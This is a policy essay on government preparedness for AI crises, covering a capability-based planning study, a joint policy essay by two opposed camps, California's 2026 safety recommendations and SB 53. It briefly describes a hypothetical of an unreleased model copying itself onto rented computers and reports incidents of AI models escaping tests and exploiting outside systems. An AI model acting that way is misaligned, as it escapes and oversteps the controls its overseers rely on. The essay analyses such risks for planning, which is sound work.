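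A company's incident report to the government achieves little if nobody there knows what to do next. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026) suggests starting with the response. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented computers. Officials can ask who would detect it, which agency would take charge and what legal power anyone would have to shut the computers down. They can discover that nobody has an answer without knowing how likely the event is.

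Armed forces and emergency planners already work this way. They describe many possible crises, list the abilities that each would require, and decide which to build. Since no government can afford them all, the paper gives two criteria for choosing:

- the ability would be useful across many possible futures
- it would provide cheap protection against the most severe ones

The choice of scenarios can distort the plans based on them. Of the 15 scenarios that the US government once used for national planning, 12 involved terrorism, so the list of abilities to develop favored those useful against terrorists. Britain had prepared for an influenza pandemic, but its plans didn't anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. To limit this bias, Mengesha and colleagues systematically vary a few features of their scenarios, such as whether someone intends the harm and whether many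 people or only a few control the AI. Their library has 28 scenarios in four groups: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks.

They then ask whether each ability would help in each scenario, whether a government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. So far they have rated only 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice. They judged that governments would need to prepare 12 of the 13 in advance. They rated up to 12 as indispensable in some loss-of-control scenarios, meaning that a government missing any one of them would fail.

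The team also compared several rules for choosing among the abilities. One rule gave priority to abilities that would help without doing much harm, and another was based only on the worst scenarios. Getting the right agencies working on a crisis quickly and acting jointly with other countries both ranked near the top under most rules. A government could therefore start on these two abilities before its officials agreed about the risks.

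That would be a useful result if it held up, but all the rules require an ability to be at least moderately effective, so some agreement between them is unsurprising. Under a rule that counted only abilities that could change the course of a crisis, mobilizing agencies qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing models already in use qualified in 32 percent. Mengesha and colleagues don't put much weight on the rankings.

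Their immediate advice is that governments should decide in advance which institution would lead in each kind of crisis, and check that it has working relationships with AI companies and foreign regulators. These steps are cheap and forbid nothing. But the method doesn't identify signs that a scenario is approaching, so a government would still need another way to decide when to act.

### What the two camps endorsed together

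In November 2025 the authors of *AI 2027*, who expect AI to transform the world rapidly, and of *AI as Normal Technology*, who expect slow change, published a joint essay, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They still disagreed about the long term, but they agreed on a fairly long list of policies:

- more research on making AI systems behave as people intend, together with controls that work even if this fails
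- a requirement that leading developers disclose their safety measures
- regular checks by independent auditors, both during training and at the end
- stronger protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers
- technical experts in government who can follow what AI can do
- a watch for any company whose AI is rapidly improving in secret

Most of these are monitoring, research and disclosure, which suggests that planners and critics can agree on the less restrictive half of the ranking. But both groups also supported a restriction, that current AI systems should not control critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centers, without human oversight. They could agree on it because the case for it depends on how unreliable AI is now, not on whether superintelligence is coming.

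They also agreed that spreading AI through the economy is generally good, which makes it harder to claim that *AI 2027* is simply an attempt to stop the technology.

Some of their shared predictions have held up less well than their policies. They all expected that AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries by itself in early 2029. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 suggests that this was wrong, at least for mathematics. The policies don't depend on that prediction, and the essay calls for measurements that both camps could use to tell which of their predicted futures is happening.

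### Whether preparation leads to restriction

Critics worry that preparation creates organizations that will later ask for restrictions. An agency set up to watch for dangerous AI has little reason to announce that there isn't any, because it might lose its budget.

California gives them some support. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The state announced the resulting recommendations in November, about fourteen months after its AI disclosure law (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under the recommendations, the state would set safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing. It could also order an immediate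 shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to build its own successors.

Planners can reply that the facts had changed. The governor's office pointed to dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. SB 53 is also hard to blame for the new proposals, because no one filed a report under that law about the Hugging Face attack. The state would probably have considered new rules after the summer's incidents even if it had never passed SB 53.

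The timing therefore doesn't show whether California followed the evidence or took an opportunity to do what some officials already wanted. Setting signposts for relaxing rules as well as for tightening them would make this easier to judge. For example, a state could drop a testing requirement if two years of tests found nothing worrying. Karnofsky's escape clauses relax a commitment when a rival pulls ahead, but not when the danger turns out to be smaller.

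In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI disputes this and says the wording of its own safety framework was ambiguous (Nolan, 2026). Whoever is right, a disclosure law that holds companies to their published plans also gives them a reason to promise less or to write more vaguely. A legislature can avoid this by setting some minimum requirements itself, but that moves the law closer to restriction.

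The staff time required is probably small for the companies involved. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares start-ups. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its September 2026 rate. The law may therefore do more to inform the public than to deter anyone.

Planners worry instead that the laws and inspection technology needed for a restriction also take time to prepare. Barak doubts that a pause in AI development would necessarily give society useful time to adapt, and warns that companies might race even harder to win customers before it ended. But he still wants researchers to work out how governments could verify a pause, so that the option is available.

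To keep that option open, officials would have to draft emergency powers and test inspection methods before anyone knew whether they were needed. This would forbid nothing, but it would make restrictions easier to impose later. Critics would have more reason to accept the preparation if the law specified the evidence required to use the powers, gave the decision to someone other than the agency that wanted them, and set an expiry date for them.
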